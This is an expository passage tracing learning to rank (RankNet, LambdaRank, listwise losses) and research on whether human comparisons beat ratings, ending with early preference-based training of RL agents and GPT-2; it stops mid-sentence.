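The ranking SVM and RankNet both pair documents only within a query, because a search engine never has to decide whether one page suits its query better than another page suits a different query. As with Bradley–Terry scores, adding the same number to every score for one query leaves the loss and the final order unchanged. In a linear scoring function like the ranking SVM's, a feature that describes only the query, such as its length, cancels out of every pair and has no effect.

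Training on pairs makes the learner's task easier. A loss that compares each score with a fixed grade forces the function to give "good" results similar scores for every query, even if word matches are plentiful for one query and scarce for another. A pairwise loss requires only that good results score higher than bad ones for the same query. As Joachims notes, two documents with identical features may then end up at very different ranks for two different queries, depending on the other documents being ranked. However, scores for different queries aren't comparable, so a result that scores 3 for one query isn't necessarily more relevant than a result that scores 1 for another.

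Pairing only results for the same query also keeps the number of pairs manageable. Burges and colleagues trained RankNet on 384,314 graded query–document examples, which gave about 3.5 million pairs. Pairing every example with every other would have given about 74 billion. But some queries still produce far more pairs than others. A query with one good result and nine bad ones yields 9 pairs, while one with ten good results and 90 bad ones yields 900, so it counts a hundred times as much when the loss is summed over all pairs. A 2006 variant of the ranking SVM corrects for this by scaling the loss for each query.

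### Where in the list a mistake falls

Users look mostly at the top of a list, but a plain pairwise loss ignores position. Burges, Ragno and Le (2006), in *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions*, illustrate the problem with a query that has two relevant documents. Suppose these rank first and last among ten results. The last one is below eight irrelevant results, so eight pairs are in the wrong order. If the relevant documents move to second and third place, only two pairs are wrong, but a user who reads just the first result now gets an irrelevant one.

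Discounted cumulative gain (DCG), which Järvelin and Kekäläinen introduced in 2000, takes position into account. Each result contributes a gain that depends on its relevance, divided by a discount that grows down the list. In the version that Burges and colleagues use,

$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{i} \frac{2^{l_i} - 1}{\log_2(1+i)},$$

where $l_i$ is the grade of the result at rank $i$. Grades of 0 to 4 give gains of 0, 1, 3, 7 and 15, so one excellent result outweighs several fair ones. A gain of 1 counts in full at rank 1, as 0.63 at rank 2, as 0.50 at rank 3 and as 0.29 at rank 10. Evaluators often stop the sum at a fixed rank, such as the end of the first page. They also usually divide by the highest DCG possible for the query, which gives normalized DCG (NDCG), a number between 0 and 1.

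With a grade of 1 for each relevant document and 0 for the rest, the example works out as follows.

| Ranks of the two relevant results | Pairs in the wrong order | DCG | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 8 | 1.29 | 0.79 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 1.13 | 0.69 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 1.63 | 1.00 |

The second row has two errors, compared with eight in the first, but its DCG is lower. A learner that counts only pairs would treat the second row as an improvement.

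Gradient descent can't maximize DCG directly because DCG's gradient is zero or undefined everywhere. A small change in the scores usually leaves the order of the results the same, so DCG doesn't change. When two results do trade places, DCG jumps.

### LambdaRank

Burges, Ragno and Le got around this by specifying the gradient without writing down a loss first. In RankNet, the pairs that include a given document each push its score up or down, and the sum of those pushes, which they call $\lambda$, is all that training needs. (Adding up the pushes before updating the network also made RankNet itself five to eight times faster to train.) Their new method, LambdaRank, sorts the documents by their current scores and multiplies the push from each pair by the amount DCG would change if the two documents swapped places:

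$$\frac{1}{1+e^{d}} \times \left| \big(2^{l_i} - 2^{l_j}\big) \left( \frac{1}{\log_2(1+r_i)} - \frac{1}{\log_2(1+r_j)} \right) \right|.$$

The first factor is the size of the RankNet gradient. In the second, $l_i$ and $l_j$ are the two grades, and $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the current ranks. The original method uses NDCG, which divides all the weights for a query by the same number.

Suppose the relevant documents are now at ranks 2 and 10. Swapping the one at rank 2 with the irrelevant document above it would raise DCG by 0.37, while swapping the one at rank 10 with the document above it would raise DCG by only 0.01. If the scores are still almost equal, the first factor is about 0.5 for every pair. RankNet then pushes both relevant documents upward with a strength of 4, since each forms eight pairs with irrelevant documents. LambdaRank pushes the one at rank 2 harder, with a strength of 1.08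 compared with 0.66 for the one at rank 10.

LambdaRank doesn't always favor the higher document. Swapping the documents at ranks 1 and 10 would raise DCG by 0.71, more than any other swap in this list. If the scores are far apart, pairs already in the right order exert almost no push, and the document at rank 10 gets a larger total push than the higher document, 1.31 against 0.37. RankNet would favor it even more, by 8 to 1.

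The team found the formula by trying ten rules and keeping the one that worked best on a validation set of web searches. The weights change whenever the order does, so it is not obvious that following such a gradient leads to a maximum of NDCG. *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART* (Burges, 2010) describes a test of whether it does. The researchers moved a trained model's parameters slightly in many random directions and checked whether NDCG fell each time. If it falls in all of 459 random directions, one can be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of directions would improve it. Trained models passed, which suggests that LambdaRank reaches at least a local maximum of NDCG. LambdaRank also works for other measures of ranking quality if one replaces the change in NDCG with the change in that measure.

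### ListNet and ListMLE

Another response was to replace pairs with a loss defined on the whole list. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2007), in *Learning to Rank*, argued that training should treat ranking as a prediction about a list. *Listwise Learning to Rank by Exploring Unique Ratings* (2020) gives an example of how pairwise training can go wrong. If the correct order is a, b, c, d and the model has c above b, a pairwise update raises b, but may raise it above a. This can happen in a single step, although the training data normally also includes the pair of a and b, which counteracts the rise as b gets close to a.

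Cao and colleagues' method, ListNet, turns the grades and the scores into two probability distributions over orderings, using the Plackett–Luce model, and penalizes the difference between them. Ten documents have 3,628,800 possible orderings, so in practice ListNet considers only which document comes first:

$$-\sum_i p_i \log q_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_k e^{l_k}}, \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

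Here $p_i$ is the chance of document $i$ coming first according to the grades, and $q_i$ is its chance according to the scores $s_i$.

ListMLE, from Xia, Liu and colleagues (2008), in *Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank*, takes a correct ordering as given and maximizes its Plackett–Luce probability. If $s_{(m)}$ is the score of the document that belongs in place $m$, the loss is

$$-\sum_{m=1}^{n-1} \log \frac{e^{s_{(m)}}}{\sum_{k=m}^{n} e^{s_{(k)}}}.$$

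With only two documents, this is exactly RankNet's loss.

The two losses can disagree about what counts as an improvement. Take three documents with grades 2, 1 and 0.

| Scores, in the order of the grades | Resulting order | ListNet loss | ListMLE loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | Correct | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| 4, 1, 0 | Correct, with a wider lead | 1.16 | 0.38 |
| 1, 2, 0 | Top two reversed | 1.25 | 1.53 |

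ListNet's loss is lowest when the scores match the grades, so it penalizes the wider lead in the second row almost as much as the mistake in the third. Xia and colleagues consider this a defect because the second row ranks everything correctly. Their objection is fair if only the order matters, but if the gaps between the grades mean something, it may be right to make the scores reflect them. ListMLE discards those gaps. It also needs a strict ordering, so anyone using graded data has to break ties between documents with the same grade.

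Xia and colleagues also proved that both losses lead to the most probable ordering, given unlimited data that meets certain conditions and a flexible enough scoring function. They counted an ordering as correct only if every document was in the right place, so swapping the last two documents was as much an error as reversing the whole list. A loss on whole lists therefore doesn't automatically give more weight to the top, and they left position-dependent penalties for later work.

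### Pointwise, pairwise and listwise losses compared

By the late 2000s, researchers commonly sorted these methods into three families by their losses.

| Family | What the loss compares | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | Each score with its own label | Fuhr's regression |
| Pairwise | Two scores for the same query | Ranking SVM, RankNet |
| Listwise | All the scores for a query together | ListNet, ListMLE |

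LambdaRank doesn't fit neatly into the table. It computes score adjustments pair by pair, but the weight of each pair depends on the two documents' positions in the whole list. Some writers classify it as pairwise and others as listwise.

The first RankNet paper provided evidence for pairwise over pointwise losses. On 2,834 test queries from a commercial search engine, a linear version of RankNet averaged an NDCG of 0.477 over the top 15 results. Two linear methods that learn from one document at a time, RankProp and PRank, averaged 0.460 and 0.412. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.01. All three functions were linear and used the same features, so the difference probably comes from the training method. But the lead over RankProp is small, and RankProp already adjusts its target values to reflect the ranking. A RankNet with a hidden layer did slightly better than the linear version,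 at 0.488.

The first release of LETOR, a benchmark package, made it easier for research groups to compare results from April 2007. Microsoft Research's *LETOR* (2017) lists the package's standard features, relevance judgments, data splits, evaluation tools and baseline methods. Xia and colleagues report that in experiments up to 2008, listwise methods usually beat pointwise and pairwise methods, and ListMLE beat ListNet. A 2015 meta-analysis of published results from many benchmark collections also supported the view that listwise methods often do best.

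These averages are weaker evidence about the losses than they seem, because published methods also differ in the kind of function they fit, how carefully their inventors tuned them, and which datasets they used. Yahoo's public competition in 2010 shows how much the choice of function can matter. *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview* (2011) describes the pointwise and pairwise objectives in use by then, but the winning entry in the main track was not purely pointwise or pairwise. *Learning to Rank Using an Ensemble of Lambda-Gradient Models* (Burges, Svore and colleagues, 2011) describes that entry, which combined models trained on LambdaRank's gradients. It relied on LambdaMART, which replaces LambdaRank's neural network with a large collection of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it.

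Burges, Ragno and Le ran a cleaner test when they compared LambdaRank with RankNet, keeping the model and the data fixed and changing only the weights on the pairs. They helped RankNet by keeping the version from whichever point in training had the best NDCG on separate validation queries. LambdaRank still did better on artificial data and on 10,000 test queries from a web search engine. At larger cutoffs, a linear LambdaRank did as well as a RankNet with a hidden layer. On a company's internal search data, with only 400 queries, LambdaRank's average was higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. The position weights therefore helped where there was enough data to tell, and LambdaRank still learned from pairs.

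## 2008 to 2019: Do people compare more reliably than they rate?

Burges and colleagues trained RankNet on pairs, but their judges had graded each document separately. Judges can also compare documents directly, but this can take many more judgments, since ten documents form 45 pairs. The extra work is worthwhile only if comparisons are more reliable than grades. Between 2008 and 2019, researchers tested this on search results, crowdsourced estimates, words, translations and chatbots. Comparisons usually did better, but the advantage varied widely between tasks, and careful handling of the ratings could remove much of it.

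### How a comparison removes a rater's offset

People use rating scales differently, so a strict rater's 3 may mean the same as a lenient rater's 4. Write the rating that person $a$ gives to item $i$ as

$$r_{ai} = q_i + b_a + e_{ai},$$

where $q_i$ is the item's true quality, $b_a$ is the rater's personal offset and $e_{ai}$ is noise that changes from one rating to the next.

Suppose one item is better than another by 0.5, the raters' offsets have a standard deviation of 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. If a different person rates each item, the difference between the ratings has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of $1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5$. The better item gets the higher rating with probability $\Phi(0.5/\sqrt{2.5})$, or 62%. If one person compares both items, the offset cancels out, the variance falls to 0.5, and the person picks the better item 76% of the time. To match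 that with ratings from separate people, one would have to average five people's ratings for each item.

The offset also cancels if one person rates both items and a researcher subtracts one rating from the other. In this model, subtracting the ratings works exactly as well as a comparison. A fair test should therefore set comparisons against pairs of ratings by the same person.

Comparing may still have an advantage, because a rater's standards can drift. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017), crowdworkers rated 180 words and phrases twice for positivity on a nine-point scale. In 37% of cases, a worker's second rating differed from the first, by an average of 1.27 points. Changes were more common after longer gaps, which suggests drift as well as momentary noise. If the offset in the example shifts between the two ratings by a random amount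 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the chance of the right order falls from 76% to 72%.

Coarse scales also hide small differences between items. If the rater in the example has to round to whole numbers, the two items get the same rating about 40% of the time. The better item gets the higher rating 50% of the time and the lower one 10%. Breaking ties with a coin toss would put 70% of pairs in the right order. A finer scale produces fewer ties, but Kiritchenko and Mohammad warn that it may overwhelm raters and make them less consistent.

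People may also judge two items differently when they see them together, perhaps because they notice a difference that they would not have expressed in their ratings. The model has no term for this effect, so only experiments can show whether it happens.

### Seven crowdsourced tasks

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each experiment had 100 participants, randomly assigned either to score items or to compare them in pairs. In one experiment, some people estimated how much of a box a circle filled, while others said which of two circles was bigger.

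The researchers then turned the scores into pairwise orderings by comparing each person's answers to consecutive questions. A tie counted as half an error. Five of the tasks had correct answers. The other two, on product taglines and the relevance of image-search results, did not, so their "error" is how often participants disagreed with one another. Guessing would give an error rate of about 50% in every row.

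| Task | Compared, 2014 | Scored, 2014 | Compared, revised | Scored, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 6% | 17% |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 17% | 20% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 20% | 29% |
| Relevance of images | 22% | 27% | 31% | 35% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 40% | 42% |
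| Quality of taglines | 29% | 31% | 44% | 42% |

In the 2014 version, comparing produced fewer errors than rating in all seven tasks. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) revised the figures, and the journal version (Shah et al., 2016) kept the revisions. In the revised figures, comparing produced fewer errors in six tasks and slightly more in the one on taglines. The gap for city distances, which had been the most striking result, shrank to 3 points. A rough calculation from the reported spread of the answers suggests that only the gaps for circles and piano notes are clearly larger than chance would produce.

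Comparing was faster than scoring in all seven tasks in both versions, taking between 44% and 73% as long in the revised figures. These times are for the whole task, so they don't show that a single comparison is quicker than a single rating. Someone who judges ten photographs in pairs may give fewer answers than someone who scores all ten.

The error rates are still surprising, because a comparison seems to contain less information than two scores. You can work out an order from scores, but you can't recover the scores from the order. Processing data cannot add information to it, a result known in information theory as the data-processing inequality. If people compared two circles by estimating both areas and subtracting, direct comparisons could be no more accurate than orders worked out from the same estimates. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare this way, so comparisons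 and scores contain different errors.

Personal offsets can't explain the gap, because each converted order came from two scores by the same person. Ties may explain part of it, since people tend to give round numbers when they estimate. Seeing two circles side by side probably also makes the task easier, which would fit the large gap for circles and the small one for counting spelling mistakes.

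### When one bit is enough

A comparison has only two outcomes, so it yields at most one bit of information, whereas a score out of 100 can yield several. Shah and colleagues asked how much less noisy comparisons must be to make up for this. In their model, a score is an item's true quality plus normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma_c$. For a comparison, normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to the difference in true quality between two items, and the sign of the result determines which is judged better, as in Thurstone's Case V.

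Suppose there are $d$ items and a large number $n$ of judgments, which the experimenter spreads evenly over the items or over the pairs. Take the best possible method of estimating the qualities, and measure its average squared error per item in the worst case. For scores, this error is

$$\sigma_c^2\,\frac{d}{n},$$

which is just the variance of the mean of $n/d$ scores. For comparisons, the 2014 theorem puts it between

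$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n}, \qquad \kappa = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2B}{\sigma}\right)\left(1-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2B}{\sigma}\right)\right),$$

where $B$ is the furthest that any item's quality can be from the average.

All these expressions contain the factor $d/n$, so collecting more judgments reduces the error at the same rate for both methods, and the better choice depends only on the noise and the range of quality. Comparing gives a smaller error if its noise is low enough, but the theorem doesn't provide a useful threshold because its upper and lower bounds are very far apart. With $B = \sigma$, the factor that multiplies $\sigma^2 d/n$ could be anywhere from about 0.00002 to about 10,000. Lee and Courtade, in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*, later improved the lower bounds.

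For items of nearly equal quality, a standard large-sample calculation gives a clearer threshold. Recording only which item won keeps $2/\pi$, or 64%, of the information that the noisy difference itself would have given. Comparisons then produce more accurate estimates than the same number of scores if

$$\sigma^2 < \frac{4}{\pi}\,\sigma_c^2, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sigma < 1.13\,\sigma_c.$$

If people compared two items by silently scoring both and subtracting, $\sigma$ would be $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_c$, or $1.41\,\sigma_c$, and matching the accuracy of scores would take 57% more comparisons. Shah et al. infer from their experiments that $\sigma$ is typically below $1.41\,\sigma_c$. Comparing may still be the worse choice, because when $\sigma$ is between $1.13\,\sigma_c$ and $1.41\,\sigma_c$, comparisons have less noise than converted scores but give less accurate results than the same number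 of original scores.

Offsets can change which method is better. In the earlier example, if a different person gives each score, $\sigma_c^2$ is 1.25 and $\sigma^2$ is 0.5, so about a third as many comparisons are enough. If a researcher can remove the offsets from the scores, $\sigma_c^2$ drops to 0.25 and scoring is better.

Shah and colleagues also estimated the items' qualities from the answers of five randomly chosen people at a time, for the three tasks where this was possible. They measured the squared error of these estimates and used Kendall's tau to compare the estimated order with the true one.

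| Task | Squared error, compared | Squared error, scored | Tau, compared | Tau, scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| City distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

Comparisons gave the better order every time. They also gave more accurate values for distances and notes, but not for spelling mistakes, where the two methods had similar error rates. The result for distances is doubtful. A tau of 0.085 means the pooled scores put only 54% of pairs in the right order, which fits the original error rate of 46% but is hard to reconcile with the revised rate of 20%. The later versions kept the old tau.

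Shah and colleagues advise experimenters to try both methods on a few items with known answers before choosing one. Questions of taste have no known answers, so experimenters have to rely on agreement between people. The choice of pairs also affects the error. For a fixed number of comparisons, the total squared error over $d$ items grows as $d^2$ if the comparisons cover all pairs evenly or if every item is compared with one common reference item, but at least as fast as $d^3$ if the items form a chain in which each is compared only with its neighbors.

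### Comparing web pages

Carterette, Bennett and colleagues (2008), in *Here or There*, had already compared the two kinds of judgment for search. Six Microsoft employees experienced in judging web pages assessed results for 51 queries from the company's search logs. For each query, the researchers collected the top five pages from three search engines, about 12 different pages on average. The assessors either graded pages on a five-point scale from "Bad" to "Perfect" or said which of two pages was better. When comparing pages, they could not declare a tie, but they could mark a page as bad, which removed it from later pairs. Two assessors judged each query by each method.

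Grades were unreliable, especially in the middle of the scale. Two assessors gave a page the same grade about 43% of the time, compared with 24% expected by chance. When one assessor graded a page "Good", the other agreed only 29% of the time and was more likely to choose "Fair".

Comparisons have fewer possible answers, so their agreement rate can't be fairly compared with that 43%. Carterette and colleagues therefore converted the grades into preferences and measured agreement on those. When one assessor preferred a page, the other preferred the same page 75% to 77% of the time in direct comparisons, but only 66% to 67% of the time when the preferences came from grades. Chance agreement would be just under 50%.

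This advantage depends partly on how one treats pages with the same grade. The researchers broke these ties at random, so two assessors would agree on them only half the time. Direct comparison would still produce more agreement than grades if assessors actually agreed on up to about 70% of the ties, but grades would produce more if they agreed on over 80%. Agreement that high seems unlikely, since assessors agreed on only about 76% of all direct comparisons, and pages with equal grades should be harder to separate than most.

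A third version of the task let assessors say that they "definitely" preferred a page. Assessors agreed much more on which page was better than on how strongly they preferred it. When one assessor definitely preferred a page, the other usually preferred it too, but said "definitely" in at most a quarter of cases.

The median comparison took 2.9 seconds and the median grade 6.3 seconds. Comparisons were faster partly because assessors saw the same page in several of them and didn't have to read it again. When a page appeared for the first time, a comparison took 3.9 seconds, which is still less time than a grade, but the assessor had usually already read the other page.

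At these speeds, comparing all 105 pairs of 15 pages would still take an assessor 5 minutes, while grading the 15 pages would take about 95 seconds. But Carterette and colleagues found that an assessor who preferred A to B and B to C also preferred A to C more than 99% of the time, so software can infer many of the answers, as a sorting program does. Together with the pages marked as bad, this cut the number of comparisons for 15 pages to about 40, which would take just under 2 minutes. About 15 well-chosen comparisons were enough if the goal was only to find out which of two search engines was better.

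Since DCG requires grades, the researchers also proposed a simpler measure of a search engine, the share of preferences that its ranking gets right. It agreed with DCG 87% of the time on which of two engines was better for a query. They calculated the new measure from the preferences they had inferred from grades, so this result supports the measure but doesn't test the direct comparisons.

### Best–worst scaling

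Showing more than two items at once also reduces the annotation work. In best–worst scaling, which Jordan Louviere developed in 1991, an annotator usually sees four items and picks the best and the worst. *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) explains that if A is best and D is worst, then A beats B, C and D, and B and C both beat D. Two choices therefore settle five of the six pairs, all except B and C.

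Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested best–worst scaling against a rating scale on 3,207 English words and short phrases. For the rating scale, twenty crowdworkers rated each term from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive). For best–worst scaling, they made twice as many random groups of four as there were terms, and ten workers picked the most positive and most negative term in each group. Each method therefore used about 64,000 annotations. A term's best–worst score is the percentage of times workers chose it as most positive minus the percentage of times they chose it as most negative.

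Nobody knows the true scores, so the researchers measured whether each method would give the same result twice. They repeatedly split the annotations into random halves, calculated scores from each half and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings were identical, and 0 means they were unrelated.

| Terms | Number | Best–worst | Rating scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,207 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
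| Single words | 1,621 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Phrases with a word like "might" or "should" | 418 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Phrases with a negation | 444 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Positive phrases with a negation | 83 | 0.79 | 0.17 |

The two methods were almost equally reliable for single words. The rating scale did very badly on positive phrases with a negation, such as "nothing wrong", and its scores for them were unrelated to those from best–worst scaling. Workers disagreed more than usual about how to rate these phrases. The phrases may also be so close in meaning that small errors change their order. This problem affects both methods, but best–worst scaling handles it much better.

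Best–worst scaling matched the rating scale's reliability of 0.95 with only 30% as many annotations. This overstates the saving in work, because each best–worst annotation means reading four terms and making two choices. To reach 0.95, workers read each term about 12 times with best–worst scaling and 10 times with the rating scale. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not measure mental effort, so their experiment shows that best–worst scaling is more reliable per annotation, but not whether it is more reliable per hour.

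### Comparing school work

Schools and exam boards have used comparisons to assess essays and other work that is hard to mark consistently. In comparative judgement, teachers repeatedly choose the better of two pieces of work, and software fits the Bradley–Terry model to their choices to give each piece a score. Some systems choose pairs adaptively, using rough early scores to match pieces of similar quality, because an excellent essay will almost always beat a poor one and the result adds little information.

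Projects that used adaptive pairing often reported reliabilities above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual reliability coefficient estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between the pieces. In 2015, Tom Bramley of the exam organization Cambridge Assessment used simulations to show that adaptive pairing inflates this coefficient.

Suppose, for example, that all the essays are equally good. A system splits them into two groups after the first rounds, and by luck the first group has won 60 of its 100 comparisons with the second. The model places the groups $\ln(60/40) = 0.41$ apart. If the next 100 comparisons were also between the groups, each group should win about 50, which would bring the total to 110 to 90 and shrink the gap to 0.20. An adaptive system instead pairs essays within each group, so nothing corrects the gap. The extra comparisons still reduce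 the calculated error of each essay's score, so the scores look well spread and precise even though the essays don't differ in quality.

A high coefficient from an adaptive system is weak evidence that teachers compare well, though the inflation doesn't show that they compare badly. A better check is to have two separate groups of judges compare the same work, using separate sets of pairs, and correlate the results. Kiritchenko and Mohammad's experiment avoids this inflation because they fixed their groups of four items at random before anyone judged them.

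### Why machine translation went back to ratings

The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which ranks competing translation systems by human judgment, changed in the opposite direction. An overview from WMT (2016) lists the methods its organizers had considered, including ratings of adequacy and fluency and rankings of whole sentences. In 2007, Chris Callison-Burch and colleagues found that annotators agreed more when they ranked translations than when they rated them on five-point scales, and ranking became the main method. A talk at WMT (2016) describes a version in which annotators ranked five translations of the same sentence. The organizers treated each ranking as ten pairwise comparisons and converted these into scores with TrueSkill, a rating system designed for online games.

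In 2016 the organizers also tried direct assessment, in which an annotator sees one translation beside a human reference translation and rates it with a slider from 0 to 100. They made this the official method in 2017. Graham (2016), in *Direct Assessment*, gave three practical reasons:

- The two methods gave similar results. Across seven language pairs, the correlation between the systems' scores under ranking and under direct assessment was between 0.92 and 0.997.
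- Ratings were cheaper. Ranking took about 8 hours of annotation per system, while 500 direct ratings took about 2.5. Graham's cautious estimate was that direct assessment would halve the time.
- The work needed fewer experts. Annotators could judge translations into English without knowing the original language, so the organizers could hire crowdworkers instead of relying on researchers. They found too few crowdworkers for most other target languages.

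Direct assessment also found almost as many statistically significant differences between systems as ranking did with the same number of judgments. Graham called this comparison unfair because the organizers had merged identical translations before ranking but not before rating, so one ranking judgment could count for several systems.

The offset model helps explain why ratings worked. The organizers standardized each annotator's ratings by subtracting that person's average and dividing by the standard deviation. If an annotator has rated many translations of typical quality, this removes most of the offset. In the earlier example, it would raise the chance that two different raters put a pair in the right order from 62% to nearly the 76% for a comparison. A 100-point slider also avoids most of the ties that a five-point scale produces.

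WMT also had a different aim from most preference labeling. It needed an average score for each system over hundreds of sentences, and averaging removes much of the noise in single ratings. A high correlation between system averages doesn't show that one person's ratings would reliably pick the better of two translations of one sentence, which is the kind of judgment a preference triplet requires.

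### ACUTE-EVAL: comparing whole conversations

Conversation is harder to evaluate than translation because a chatbot can give good individual replies and still repeat itself over a whole conversation. Researchers usually compared two possible next replies, which misses such faults, or had people chat with a bot and then rate it on a scale such as 1 to 4. Li, Weston and Roller combined the two approaches in *ACUTE-EVAL* (2019). Their annotators read two complete conversations side by side and chose between the two chatbots, ignoring the people the chatbots were talking to.

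Li and colleagues first tested 13 ways of asking the question, each with about 20 annotators and a pair of conversations that had a clear winner. When annotators chose the more interesting speaker, 70% to 87% of them gave the most popular answer, depending on the wording. If 20 people answered at random, the most popular answer would get about 59% on average. For engagingness, the best question was "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?", with 88% agreement. The reliability of a comparison therefore depends partly on the question, and a test that uses poor wording may underrate pairwise comparison. The exact percentages are uncertain, however, because the researchers chose the wordings using only one pair of conversations per task.

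They then compared seven chatbots and human speakers in all 28 pairings, using conversations with people. The results formed a consistent order, with no cycles. To see whether comparing was more sensitive than rating, they counted the statistically significant differences under each method, taking the ratings from earlier papers.

| Test | Pairings with known ratings | Significant with ratings | Significant with comparisons |
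|---|---|---|---|
| Engagingness, discussing Wikipedia topics | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Engagingness, casual chat | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Interestingness, casual chat | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Humanness, casual chat | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Comparisons found more differences in three of the four tests, but ratings found more in the test of engagingness in casual chat. The numbers are small, and the earlier papers' ratings were collected under different conditions, so the table only modestly supports the claim that comparisons are more sensitive.

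Comparisons also had practical advantages. Li and colleagues argue that ratings from different papers are hard to compare because the first systems annotators see affect how they rate the rest. Researchers who introduce a new chatbot therefore have to collect new ratings for the old ones too. With ACUTE-EVAL, they can reuse saved conversations and have new annotators compare old and new systems directly. They can also easily catch careless annotators by including a pair with an obvious answer, whereas a rating has no obviously correct value.

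To save more time, Li and colleagues tried having each chatbot talk to itself. When annotators compared these "self-chats" for engagingness, the differences were significant in all nine casual-chat pairings, and most chatbots ranked in the same order as when they talked to people. The exception was a model from Hugging Face, which ranked fifth of the eight speakers when it talked to people but lost to every other chatbot in self-chats because its conversations quickly became unnatural. Annotators could readily agree about those conversations, but their judgments did not reflect how the model behaved with people.

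The same research group at Facebook soon used ACUTE-EVAL as the main form of evaluation for a new chatbot, described in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020). The team used self-chats for some early decisions about models and settings, where full tests would have cost too much, and kept conversations with people for the final stage.

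## 2017 to 2022: How comparisons became training data for language models

Li and colleagues used comparisons to test which chatbot was better. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic worked out how to train systems on comparisons as well, first with simulated robots and video games and then with language models.

### Clips of robots and games

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. Someone has to write the function that computes the reward, which is hard for a task like scrambling an egg. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead had people judge the behavior of an agent that controlled a simulated robot or played an Atari game. A person watched two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one,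 declared a tie or answered "can't tell". A neural network learned a reward function from these answers while the agent trained to maximize the predicted rewards.

Each record contains the two clips and a label $\mu$, which divides a probability of 1 between them. The preferred clip gets all of it, and in a tie each clip gets half. The researchers left out the "can't tell" pairs. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total predicted rewards for the clips, the Bradley–Terry model gives $P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \sigma(R_1 - R_2)$, and the loss for one record is

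$$-\mu_1 \log P(1 \text{ beats } 2) - \mu_2 \log P(2 \text{ beats } 1).$$

This is RankNet's loss, including its treatment of ties.

The plain formula treats a mistake as almost impossible when one clip is far better, but people make some slips however easy the choice is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random:

$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = 0.9\,\sigma(R_1 - R_2) + 0.05.$$

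The predicted chance of winning now stays below 95%, however large the lead. If the network scores one clip 10 points higher and the person picks the other, the loss is about 3 instead of 10, so a single mistaken choice has less effect on training.

Unlike preference triplets, these records have no prompt. The two clips usually began in different situations, and the researchers told the human judges to ignore how the agent had got into each situation.

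The method needed little human time. People took three to five seconds on average to make a comparison. With 700 comparisons per task, the agents did nearly as well on simulated robotics as agents that received the true reward. Results on Atari were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons per game. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had written a reward function. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour.

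Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found that people could give consistent comparisons of clips much more easily than consistent scores, especially in the robotics tasks. This was a practical observation. Their experiment on the subject tested how well the network learns from each kind of label, using a program that knew the true reward in place of a person. In one version, the program marked which clip had earned more reward. In the other, it gave the exact total for each clip, which the network learned to predict by minimizing squared error.

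Predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting total rewards in the robotics tasks. On Atari the results varied by game, and neither method was consistently better. The researchers suggest that exact totals were hard to predict in the robotics tasks because rewards there vary widely in size. On Atari they had avoided this difficulty by reducing rewards to little more than a plus or minus sign. The labels came from a program that never made mistakes, so the experiment does not show whether people are more reliable when they compare than when they give scores.

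The timing of the labels also mattered. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the network learned only part of the true reward. On Pong, a table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. Collecting new comparisons during training prevented this because people could judge the agent's new behavior.

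### The best of four texts

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They trained it to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts.

Ziegler and colleagues first asked annotators, hired through Scale AI, to rate each text from 1 to 10, but they gave this up for several reasons. Good annotators used the scale differently from one another, so the researchers had to adjust the ratings before combining them. When most ratings were 7 or 8, a careless annotator could pass the quality checks by always giving one of those numbers. The ratings also drifted during training because annotators got used to the changing quality of the model's writing. The researchers accepted that a rating can contain more information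 than a choice between texts, but they found it hard to tell whether an annotator was rating well.

Annotators instead picked the best of four completions. They had to read the prompt only once for all four, which saves time when the prompt is a news article. The record is $(x, y_0, y_1, y_2, y_3, b)$, where $b$ is the number of the chosen completion, and the loss is

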